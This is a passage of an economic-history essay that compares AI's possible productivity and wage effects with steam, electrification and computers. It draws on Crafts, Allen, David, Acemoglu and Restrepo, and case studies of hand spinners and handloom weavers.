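| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

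*Percentage points added to yearly growth in British labour productivity.*

For the first seventy years in the table, steam's contribution is almost too small to measure. Crafts's national figures imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, so even in the decades when steam contributed most, it accounted for between a sixth and a third of the growth. He concludes that an account of nineteenth-century British growth based mainly on steam "is surely misconceived".

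Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution is different from comparing it with the steam engine, though people who make the first comparison often have the engine in mind. Britain industrialised for decades with very little steam. Inventors designed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals helped Birmingham and Manchester grow into industrial centres.

### Why steam took eighty years

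| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

*Costs are in the prices of the day, for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal. The 1760 cost is for an engine in a mine.*

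Steam did not match water power until 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent. Before then, it was often not worth the cost. Watt's low-pressure engines used a lot of coal, although they needed only 12.5 pounds to do the work for which the earlier Newcomen engines needed 30. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

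Cornish tin mines were using high-pressure steam engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills had cheaper coal and found the new engines worth buying only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Until then, a mill owner with a good water wheel had little reason to replace it. Steam power cost as much per horsepower in 1830 as it had in 1800, although prices in general had fallen, so its real cost may have risen in the textile districts. Crafts assumes that the real cost did not change over those thirty years and reports that other plausible assumptions would not change his main conclusions.

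Steam took a long time to raise productivity mainly because it was a small part of the economy. In 1830, steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital. Horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, slightly faster than the 3.9 per cent of 1870 to 1910. But income from engines made up only 0.1 per cent of national income in the earlier period, compared with 2.2 per cent in the later one, so similar growth in horsepower added about twenty times as much to productivity in the later period. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

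The same arithmetic applies to AI. A technology can grow very quickly and still add little to national growth while it is a small part of the economy. The delay depends on how quickly its share rises, and need not be eighty years. It was shorter for railways, which made their largest contribution to Britain's growth within a few decades of the first major line opening between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. By 1855, railway capital was equal to 30 per cent of Britain's GDP.

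The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Crafts gets about eighty years by starting from Watt's engine. Starting from the first major railway would give twenty to forty years, and starting from Newcomen's engine would give well over a century. The same problem arises with AI, because neural networks are decades older than the chatbots that made them widely known.

### Electricity and the redesign of factories

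Stanford economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison between electricity and computers. He wrote *Computer and Dynamo* to help economists puzzled that rapid innovation had brought such slow productivity gains. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*.

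The reason was how factories distributed power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work, and workers spent much of their time oiling the shafts and tightening the belts.

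Manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys and shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor did not change. Later, factories adopted "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Finally they gave each machine its own motor, a system called "unit drive".

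Unit drive removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so manufacturers could build light, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through more quickly, and could change one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. In the 1960s, some older plants were still using a motor to turn their original line shafts.

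Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery. Electricity's share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent by 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions that happened to coincide.

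Other changes probably helped electricity raise productivity, however. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War and that laws in the early 1920s kept it low. Industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Power from large utilities had also become much cheaper, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a chance to build new plants. If several independent changes had to coincide, the forty-year lag is partly an accident of American history, and using it as a timetable for AI would be a mistake.

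A productivity surge does not have to come at the expense of pay. American factory wages jumped at the same time as productivity. However, scarce labour probably helped cause the surge as well as benefiting from it, and growth accounts cannot separate the two effects.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see "the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a mismatch economists call the Solow paradox. Crafts found the paradox less puzzling after comparing computers with steam. Between 1974 and 1990, information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, far more than steam ever added in Britain. Between 1996 and 2001 it added 1.79 points a year.

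Part of this difference comes from how prices are measured. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine twice as powerful at the same price counts as a large price cut. Steam engine prices have no equivalent adjustment. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little less than 0.2 points a year to the contribution of computers. Without it, computers would still be ahead of steam at its peak.

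Computers accounted for half of American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Total growth was only 1.36 per cent a year, so Solow was right that there was no boom. But a new technology can make a large contribution even when total growth is slow, if other sources of growth are weak. The same applies to AI. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) notes that AI's modest measured contribution has already been called a "productivity paradox". Kishtainy thinks AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, if computers are any guide.

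The apparent rough halving of the lag from each case to the next is weak evidence of a pattern, because there are only three cases and the starting dates are partly a matter of choice.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers a more general explanation for these delays. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to redesign their processes, train staff and develop new products. These complementary investments are often intangible, and national accounts measure them poorly.

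Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a day. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so the statistics show a 10 per cent fall in productivity. The ten employees have been making something valuable, a better-organised firm, but nobody has counted it as output. When they return to production, the firm produces 120 units a day and measured productivity rises by a third. This overstates the improvement, because some of the new output comes from an earlier investment that is missing from the accounts. On a chart, the measurement error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

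Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than the cost of replacing its buildings and equipment, they treat part of the excess as intangible capital. In their revised summary, they calculate that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. AI's effect on the statistics was then small but growing.

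These estimates depend on share prices, so they will overstate capital if investors are too optimistic about a technology. The J-curve is also hard to test early on, because a firm that wastes money on a useless technology shows the same initial dip in productivity as one that invests wisely, and only the later rise distinguishes them.

Between 2004 and 2017, the gap between the adjusted and official productivity levels grew by about 0.3 per cent a year. An error of that size could hide a contribution as large as that of steam in the 1850s, but not an economy growing several times faster than normal, unless unmeasured investment in AI were far larger than unmeasured investment in computers had been.

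### What growth accounts leave out

Crafts's figures omit spillovers, the gains that a technology brings to people who neither make it nor pay for it. He thinks steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards. The Corliss engine, which British industry first installed in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in large plants and cities. Steamships cut the cost of trade and allowed countries to specialise. Counting these effects would raise steam's estimated contribution to productivity growth mostly after 1850, which would strengthen the case that its gains came late.

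Growth accounts also miss benefits and harms that have no price. A free online service may be worth a lot to its users while adding almost nothing to GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the J-curve, and cite Syverson's finding that it was too small to explain the recent slowdown in productivity. For the nineteenth century, the missing benefits include longer lives, and the missing harms include crowded, polluted cities.

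Crafts's method measures how much steam contributed to growth, but it also leaves open how much slower Britain would have grown without it. Investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps better water wheels, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. But steam may have prompted investment that nobody would otherwise have made.

Population growth may have hidden the effect of new technology on income per person in the early Industrial Revolution. Clark Nardinelli's article for the online encyclopedia Econlib describes a simulation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which rapid population growth could have substantially reduced British income per person between 1760 and 1830 if technology had not improved. Income per person actually rose slightly, so new technology may have had a large effect by preventing a decline.

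The labour term in the growth-accounting equation is a total, so it may stay the same when a machine replaces a skilled worker who then takes a worse job.

### A new method of invention

Historians still treat the Industrial Revolution as a turning point, even though steam added so little to productivity before 1830. Almost two decades after his study of steam, Crafts (2021) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run without causing rapid productivity growth in the short run.

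Engineers built high-pressure steam engines before anyone could fully explain why they were more efficient. Once the theory of heat explained this, around 1850, engineers put much more effort into raising the pressure further.

A new method of invention can eventually raise productivity a great deal while making little difference at first. In an economy where productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, a better production technique might raise productivity by 10 per cent once, while a better method of invention might raise the growth rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The better method would take nineteen years to catch up, but after a century it would have made the economy 64 per cent more productive than it would have been at 1 per cent growth.

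Crafts thought AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it may make research and development more productive. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he called it "highly likely" that AI would eventually raise productivity, but cautioned that the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies had taken time to develop.

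Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, make a similar distinction using three older inventions. They ask which of them generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, computer code and the like, most resembles:

- **The light bulb** made most kinds of work easier and safer. Productivity grew faster while it was spreading, but once every workplace had electric light, growth returned to its earlier rate at a higher level of output.
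- **The dynamo**, which generates electricity, kept improving and prompted other inventions, such as the redesigned factory. Each one had its own light-bulb effect, and the effects overlapped, so growth stayed high for longer.
- **The microscope** made research itself more efficient. An invention of this kind can keep growth higher for as long as researchers continue to benefit from it.

Speed of adoption matters most if AI is like the light bulb. If AI eventually raises output per worker by 10 per cent and takes forty years to spread, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year. If it takes ten years, it adds almost a full point a year, but only for those ten years. Output ends up at the same level either way, but faster adoption would bring the gains forward and leave workers less time to adjust.

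Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They relied on indirect signs, including patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics people asked AI about, because in mid-2025 there were only "green shoots" of quantitative evidence. They also note that current growth includes gains from earlier information technology, which are fading. If the contribution of those gains to annual growth falls by half a percentage point and generative AI adds half a point, total growth will not change.

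Comparing AI with a method of invention better supports the claim that its effects will be large than the claim that they will come quickly. Even if AI greatly speeds up discovery, which evidence from research would have to show, firms still have to turn discoveries into products and reorganise around them. Anyone who expects the whole change within a decade has to explain why those later steps will speed up too.

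### The arithmetic of "ten times bigger, ten times faster"

Demis Hassabis says that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, and he expects the whole change within about a decade. Income per person is a natural measure for testing his claim.

Econlib reports Crafts's estimates of British income per person in 1970 dollars: about $400 in 1760, $430 in 1800, $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860. Income therefore doubled in a century, growing by an average of 0.7 per cent a year, but only a quarter of the gain came in the first seventy years.

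"Ten times faster" means that the change takes ten years instead of a hundred. If income doubles in those ten years, it grows by about 7 per cent a year. That figure doesn't account for "ten times bigger", which could mean at least two things. The percentage gain could be ten times as large, so that income rises by 1,000 per cent instead of 100 per cent and ends up eleven times as high. Or income could double ten times instead of once, which would make it 1,024 times as high.

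| Reading | Income at the end, starting from 100 | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same doubling, only faster | 200 | 7% | 2% |
| Ten times the percentage gain | 1,100 | 27% | 8% |
| Ten doublings | 102,400 | 100% | 26% |

Hassabis's hundredfold figure fits both the second and third readings. The average yearly gain, as a share of starting income, is a hundred times Britain's under the second reading, while under the third, incomes double a hundred times as often. The third leaves people about ninety-three times richer than the second. The Decoder's headline about ten industrial revolutions in a decade suggests ten doublings, but that is the outlet's paraphrase.

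The last column of the table matters because Hassabis doesn't always limit his claim to a decade. McDowell records him talking at Stanford about using the solar system's resources within "the next 10, 20, 30 years". Over thirty years, a single doubling needs growth of only about 2 per cent a year, which would hardly count as a revolution. The slogan can therefore describe anything from ordinary growth to an economy that doubles every year.

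Even the slowest of the ten-year readings is very fast by the standards of steam and electricity. British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, partly because the workforce grew. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year during the 1920s, but in the whole private economy it grew by only about 2 per cent. To match the 7 per cent reading without a huge increase in capital per worker, AI would have to raise productivity across the entire economy faster than electrification and related changes raised it in factories during their best decade.

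Hassabis could reply that steam and electricity are the wrong guide because neither could help invent its successors. According to The Decoder, he also thinks AI is somewhat overhyped in the short run and underappreciated over about ten years, so slow growth today doesn't contradict him. But a decade is too short for a long J-curve. If income grows by 2 per cent a year for the first five years, it will have to grow by more than 12 per cent a year for the next five to double within the decade.

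The speed would also change who has to adjust. In Britain between 1760 and 1860, average income took longer than a working life to double, so part of the adjustment could come from young people choosing different trades from their parents. If a change of the same size took ten years, people already working in a trade would have to do most of the adjusting.

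## Wage records: whether workers gained from early industrialisation

Income per person in Britain doubled between 1760 and 1860, but historians still disagree about how much of the early gain reached workers. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Economic historians call the decades in which real wages lagged behind output per worker *Engels' pause*. Estimates of how long the pause lasted, and whether there was much of one, depend on the wage series used.

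### How historians build a real-wage series

The basic method is to collect records of money wages, estimate what a worker earned in a year, and divide by the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The economic historian Robert Allen devised a widely used "respectability" basket, which supplies one adult with 2,500 calories a day. *Unreal Wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2016) lists a year's contents, including 234 kilograms of bread, 26 kilograms of meat, 182 litres of beer, five metres of linen, and some soap, candles and fuel. If a man's annual pay buys two baskets, he can support himself and one other adult.

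Charles Feinstein and Gregory Clark compiled rival price indices for the early industrial period, and Clark's implies that living standards rose much faster. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built a third index from what he considered the best parts of both, and it came out much closer to Feinstein's. The dispute continued because deciding which parts are best takes judgement.

The number of days worked is an even bigger problem. Most surviving records give a day's pay, and historians have usually multiplied it by 250 to get a year's. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) cites scattered evidence suggesting that people sometimes worked as few as 165 days a year in the Middle Ages and as many as 330 during the Industrial Revolution. A labourer on 20 pence a day earns 5,000 pence in 250 days but 6,600 in 330, so the usual assumption could understate industrial incomes by about a quarter.

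Most long wage series also follow only men. Around 1800, men on annual contracts earned about twice as much as women. Until the nineteenth century, an unskilled man's pay could not support a couple and three children at Allen's respectable standard, so families also needed the earnings of wives and children. Suppose a father earns 10 shillings a week and a mother earns 5. If his pay rises by a tenth and she loses her work, a series of men's wages shows a 10 per cent gain, but the family's income has fallen by more than a quarter.

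### Allen's case for a long pause

The best-known estimates of the pause come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, the real wage rose faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

| Period | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Real wage |
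|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.61 |

*Allen's estimates of yearly growth in Britain, in per cent.*

The worst years for wages were 1800 to 1830, when they did not grow at all. The profit rate, which is yearly profit divided by the value of the capital stock, rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Allen calculates profits by subtracting wages and land rents from national income, so if he has underestimated wages, he has overestimated profits by the same amount.

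Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. After 1800, new technology let each worker do what had previously taken more than one, which in his model has the same effect as adding workers who need equipment. A growing urban population also needed houses and streets. Employers could not easily replace capital with labour. Allen puts the *elasticity of substitution* between them at about 0.2, meaning that if labour became 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners took a larger share of income.

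The same profits later ended the pause in wage growth by funding investment. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers saved nothing on average, while capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents. As income moved towards capitalists, the country saved more, and investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

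Allen used the model to test two older theories. Karl Marx blamed labour-saving technology for stagnant wages, and Thomas Malthus blamed population growth. When Allen held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the simulated economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he restored productivity growth but removed population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output and the pause disappeared. In his account, the pause therefore needed both causes. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were keeping up, so he concludes that the deciding factor was whether capital had caught up.

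Other historians have blamed the pause on bad luck. War with France and poor harvests made food expensive early in the century, and the Corn Laws kept it expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause and its end without these events, which he takes as a sign that they were incidental. That conclusion is hasty, because a model can fit the record and still leave out a real cause. He also derived the low elasticity from a fall in labour's share between 1770 and 1860, so if that share did not fall, his explanation loses its main support.

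Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, found similarly gloomy results for families. He adjusted the earnings of male and female manual workers for unemployment, the number of people they supported, and the costs of moving to towns. After these adjustments, a typical working-class family in the 1850s was less than 15 per cent better off than one in the 1780s, a gain of at most about 0.2 per cent a year. Allen took his money wages from Feinstein, so the two results are not independent.

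### Crafts's reply: a smaller gap and slow growth

By 2019, economists writing about automation were citing Allen's figures as a warning. Carl Benedikt Frey, for example, described a period in which the gains from new technology went overwhelmingly to industrialists. Nicholas Crafts, who had found that steam added very little to growth before 1830, thought this a misleading picture of the Industrial Revolution. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) first corrected the figures. He calculated that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and that Allen's own price index gives an 18 per cent rise in real wages.

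| Estimate | Rise between 1780 and 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen published it | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer national accounts | 38% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings, Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | 46.5% |

The lowest wage estimate implies that workers received a small part of the gain, while the highest implies that their wages rose faster than output per worker. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer the optimistic series, so he kept Allen's wage data and combined them with the newer national accounts. On these figures, output per worker rose 43.9 per cent between 1770 and 1840 and real earnings rose 27.1 per cent. Output per worker still rose 1.6 times as much as earnings, compared with 3.8 times in the figures Frey used.

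Crafts's more important point is that historians divide money wages by the cost of living to find what workers could buy, but should divide them by the average price of everything the country produces to find labour's share of national income. These two prices diverged in early industrial Britain because exported manufactures such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food. An employer could therefore pay workers a steady share of the value of what they made, even though that pay bought little more bread.

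The choice of price index is enough to decide the argument about profits. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 26 per cent on Crafts's estimates, and wages rose by 34 per cent when adjusted for the prices of national output. Labour's share of income therefore rose from 55.8 to 59.2 per cent. Adjusting the same money wages for the cost of living instead gives a rise of only 16 per cent and makes labour's share appear to fall to about 51 per cent. Allen had to use the cost of living because annual estimates of output prices did not yet exist.

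Profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of land. Rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent, while labour's share barely changed, from 61.0 to 60.2 per cent. Crafts calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich, and he has the better evidence on shares. Allen's own later estimates, which use contemporary tables of social classes and their incomes, support him, putting labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

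His figures are rough. Labour's share jumps to 65.3 per cent in 1850 and falls back ten years later, so small movements mean little. His two methods of calculating total factor productivity also give different growth rates for 1800 to 1830, 0.38 and 0.54 per cent a year.

Both of those rates are low, however, and Crafts thinks they explain most of the slow growth in wages, because there was little extra output to share. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of workers, and most other trades had changed little. Population growth had also accelerated to 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that before industrialisation, population growth that fast would have reduced real wages by about 25 per cent. Instead they rose by about 12 per cent, which he considers "really quite a good outcome".

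### What longer working years do to the picture

Humphries and Weisdorf avoided having to estimate days worked by using 6,800 payments made between 1260 and 1850 to men hired by the year. These men usually received board and lodging as well as cash, so the researchers added the cost of Allen's basket to each wage. The resulting incomes rise from about 1600 onwards with only small interruptions, the worst during the French wars of the 1790s. They follow national output per person much more closely than the older series do, and so give less support to the idea of a pause in wage growth.

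Humphries and Weisdorf still find what they describe as a more nuanced version of Engels' pause. In their series, labour's share falls from more than 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to less than 60 per cent during early industrialisation, then recovers to about 65 per cent.

Workers seem to have earned the higher incomes by working more days. If men on annual contracts and day labourers earned about the same over a year, dividing the annual income by the day wage gives an estimate of how many days a labourer had to work. The estimate is fewer than 150 days for much of the later Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A man who goes from 250 days to 325 at the same daily rate earns 30 per cent more in a year but has 75 fewer days of rest. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether people chose to work more to buy new goods or had to because they had more dependants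 and less bargaining power.

Longer working years also inflate output per worker. Allen acknowledged he had not adjusted for them, so some of the productivity growth he reports may come from people working more.

The main weakness of the annual series is its assumption that annual and daily workers earned the same. Humphries and Weisdorf tried assuming that day labourers earned a premium for their less secure work, and the trend barely changed. Their evidence still comes mainly from farms and households, and they assume that competition for unskilled workers kept pay elsewhere in line. By 1871, only 16 per cent of hired farm workers in England were annual servants. The series is good evidence against the 250-day assumption but weaker evidence about pay in the new industrial towns.

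### Where the two sides agree

Everyone in this debate accepts that industrialisation eventually made British workers better off, but they disagree about when. Econlib reports that pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, or earlier. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who accept that wages caught up with productivity in the long run but note that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime.

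Both sides also find that capital's share of income grew. Both use averages, so their results don't rule out severe losses in particular trades. Crafts himself says mechanisation was "devastating" for some workers, including the handloom weavers.

### Displacement and reinstatement

To explain how machines can affect average pay, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by capital. When machines take over tasks that people did, demand for labour falls, which is the *displacement effect*. Automation also makes production cheaper, and the savings raise demand for the tasks that people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, automation puts downward pressure on wages when the displacement effect is larger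 than the productivity effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* that the more powerful counterweight is the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines, which they call the *reinstatement effect*. Crafts sees something like it in nineteenth-century Britain, where the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846 as new kinds of work appeared.

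Suppose labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do, so the average wage is output per worker multiplied by that share. If people do 80 per cent of tasks and output per worker is 100, the average wage is 80. If machines then take over a quarter of those tasks, people do 60 per cent, and output per worker has to rise by a third, to 133, to keep the average wage at 80.

| Tasks done by people | Output per worker | Average wage |
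|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 80 |
| 60% | 110 | 66 |
| 60% | 133 | 80 |
| 60% | 150 | 90 |
| 70%, after new tasks appear | 114 | 80 |

The second row is what *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls a "so-so" technology. It is good enough to replace people but raises output by only 10 per cent, so the average wage falls by more than a sixth. A much more productive technology that took over the same number of tasks could raise pay. The last row shows reinstatement, in which new tasks bring people's share back to 70 per cent. Output per worker then has to rise by only 14 per cent to keep wages level.

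Crafts's figures for 1770 to 1800 fit the same arithmetic. Labour's share fell from 61.0 to 55.8 per cent, so output per worker had to rise by about 9 per cent to keep wages level, after adjusting for the prices of national output. Output per worker rose by 14 per cent, and wages adjusted in this way rose by 4 per cent. Crafts therefore thinks that the term "Engels' pause", if it applies to labour's share at all, fits the late eighteenth century better than the early nineteenth.

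Labour's share of income will not exactly equal its share of tasks. If automated tasks become very cheap, people may spend a smaller part of their income on them, which leaves more for human work. Labour's share can also fall even if workers keep doing the same tasks, as it does in Allen's model when capital is scarce.

### What a pause would mean with AI

If wages stagnate after firms adopt AI, the cause could be weak productivity or displacement, and the outlook for workers depends on which it is. If output per worker and wages both rise by 3 per cent over ten years, labour's share has not changed, and workers have gained little because productivity has grown little. Pay should then rise if AI later raises productivity. If output per worker instead rises by a third and wages don't move, the gains have gone to owners of capital. Waiting for productivity to rise further won't help workers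 unless new tasks appear or output grows fast enough to outweigh the loss of old ones.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think displacement has already accelerated, especially in manufacturing. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to this acceleration, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Labour's share of national income helps to distinguish them, if economists measure it with the right prices. AI might make software and legal advice much cheaper while rents keep rising. Workers' share could then stay constant while their pay bought little more than before, as happened to British workers when cloth became cheap but bread did not.

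A faster transition could shorten a pause in wage growth by bringing the productivity gains sooner. The table below uses a simple case in which people's share of tasks falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

| Time over which the share falls | Yearly growth in output per worker | Average wage after ten years (80 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Forty years | 2% | 91 |
| Ten years | 2% | 73 |
| Ten years | 4% | 89 |
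| Ten years | 7% | 118 |

If AI displaces tasks four times as fast but growth stays at 2 per cent, wages fall for ten years. They then take more than four years to recover, even if displacement stops. At 4 per cent growth, wages never fall. The last row uses the mildest reading of Demis Hassabis's claim, in which income doubles in a decade. At that rate, people's share of tasks would have to fall to about 40 per cent before the average wage stopped rising. Pay is therefore most at risk if AI spreads quickly but adds little to output.

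Allen's theory also has mixed implications for AI. Large profits could finance the necessary investment sooner than they did in Britain, where capital took decades to catch up. But faster technical progress would also create a larger initial shortage of capital, which would shift more income to the owners of capital. In Allen's model, extra capital eventually raised labour's share of income because capital and labour were poor substitutes. If AI can do most of what people do, extra investment in it could reduce labour's share further.

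New tasks may also appear more slowly than old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo point to a mismatch between the skills new technologies require and those workers have, which slows adjustment and reduces the productivity gain. A ten-year transition would probably make the mismatch worse than a forty-year one, because schools would have less time to change what they teach. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn that firms may automate too much, at the expense of other technologies that would raise productivity more.

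## Case studies of trades that machines replaced

In Britain between about 1770 and 1850, machines took over the work of hand spinners, handloom weavers and the farm labourers who threshed grain. In the United States between the world wars, automatic exchanges replaced most local telephone operators. The four cases differ in how quickly the work disappeared and in what other work people could find.

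### Hand spinners

Until the 1770s, women and children made most British yarn on spinning wheels at home. Benjamin Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* puts their number at about 700,000, or 8 per cent of the population, which probably made spinning the largest employment outside farming. His earlier paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to a fifth of women and children did this work.

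Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, estimates that a good spinner working full time earned about 8 pence a day in the mid-eighteenth century, but that a typical one worked 40 per cent of full time and earned 3.2 pence. Humphries and Schneider dispute the full-time figure because they doubt Allen's theory that high wages led inventors to mechanise spinning. Both sides agree that most spinners earned little and that their families needed the money, especially in the months when farms had no work for women.

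Hand-driven spinning machines appeared in the 1760s, and factories with water wheels followed from about 1770. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of labour on Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine of about 1780, and 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Cotton spinners lost their work first, and wool and flax spinners later. By the 1830s, about sixty years after the first machines, factories had taken over spinning completely.

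Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider reconstructed what happened from more than 200 written sources. Around 1770, the travel writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he described women's work. In 1834, a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes what work women could get. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work, and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also compared places that appear in both surveys. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning in Young's time. By 1834, none did, and half had only little or irregular work for women.

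These surveys describe places, so they can't show what happened to individual spinners. Farms were also hiring fewer people at the time, which probably accounts for some of the lost work. But a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Allen, who disagrees with Schneider about wages, also calls the spinners the first example of mass technological unemployment.

Factory spinners earned about twice as much as hand spinners had, but few of the women who lost work could take the new jobs. Even in 1851, yarn factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The early mills stood beside fast rivers, far from most spinners' homes, and had few jobs for men, so a family that moved to a mill might lose the father's wage. Many mill owners hired orphans from the workhouse instead.

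Humphries and Schneider think the loss of spinning work made women dependent on husbands who did not yet earn enough to support a family, and that it drove up spending on poor relief. Workers smashed spinning machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing.

### The rise and fall of handloom weaving

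Cheap machine-made yarn still had to be woven into cloth, and in the 1780s people did this by hand. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that the weavers' good years helped to bring about their ruin. The sequence went as follows:

1. Spinning factories flooded the market with yarn, and merchants needed many more weavers to use it.
2. Weavers' pay rose. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier relation to that of building labourers.
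3. Expensive weavers made even a poor machine worth using. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 made about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because factories ran longer hours and employed women at lower pay, and because a new machine for preparing the yarn let one worker mind two looms.
4. Once the loom was in use, engineers kept improving it. It averaged about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.
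5. The price of cloth fell, and hand weavers had to accept less for each piece.

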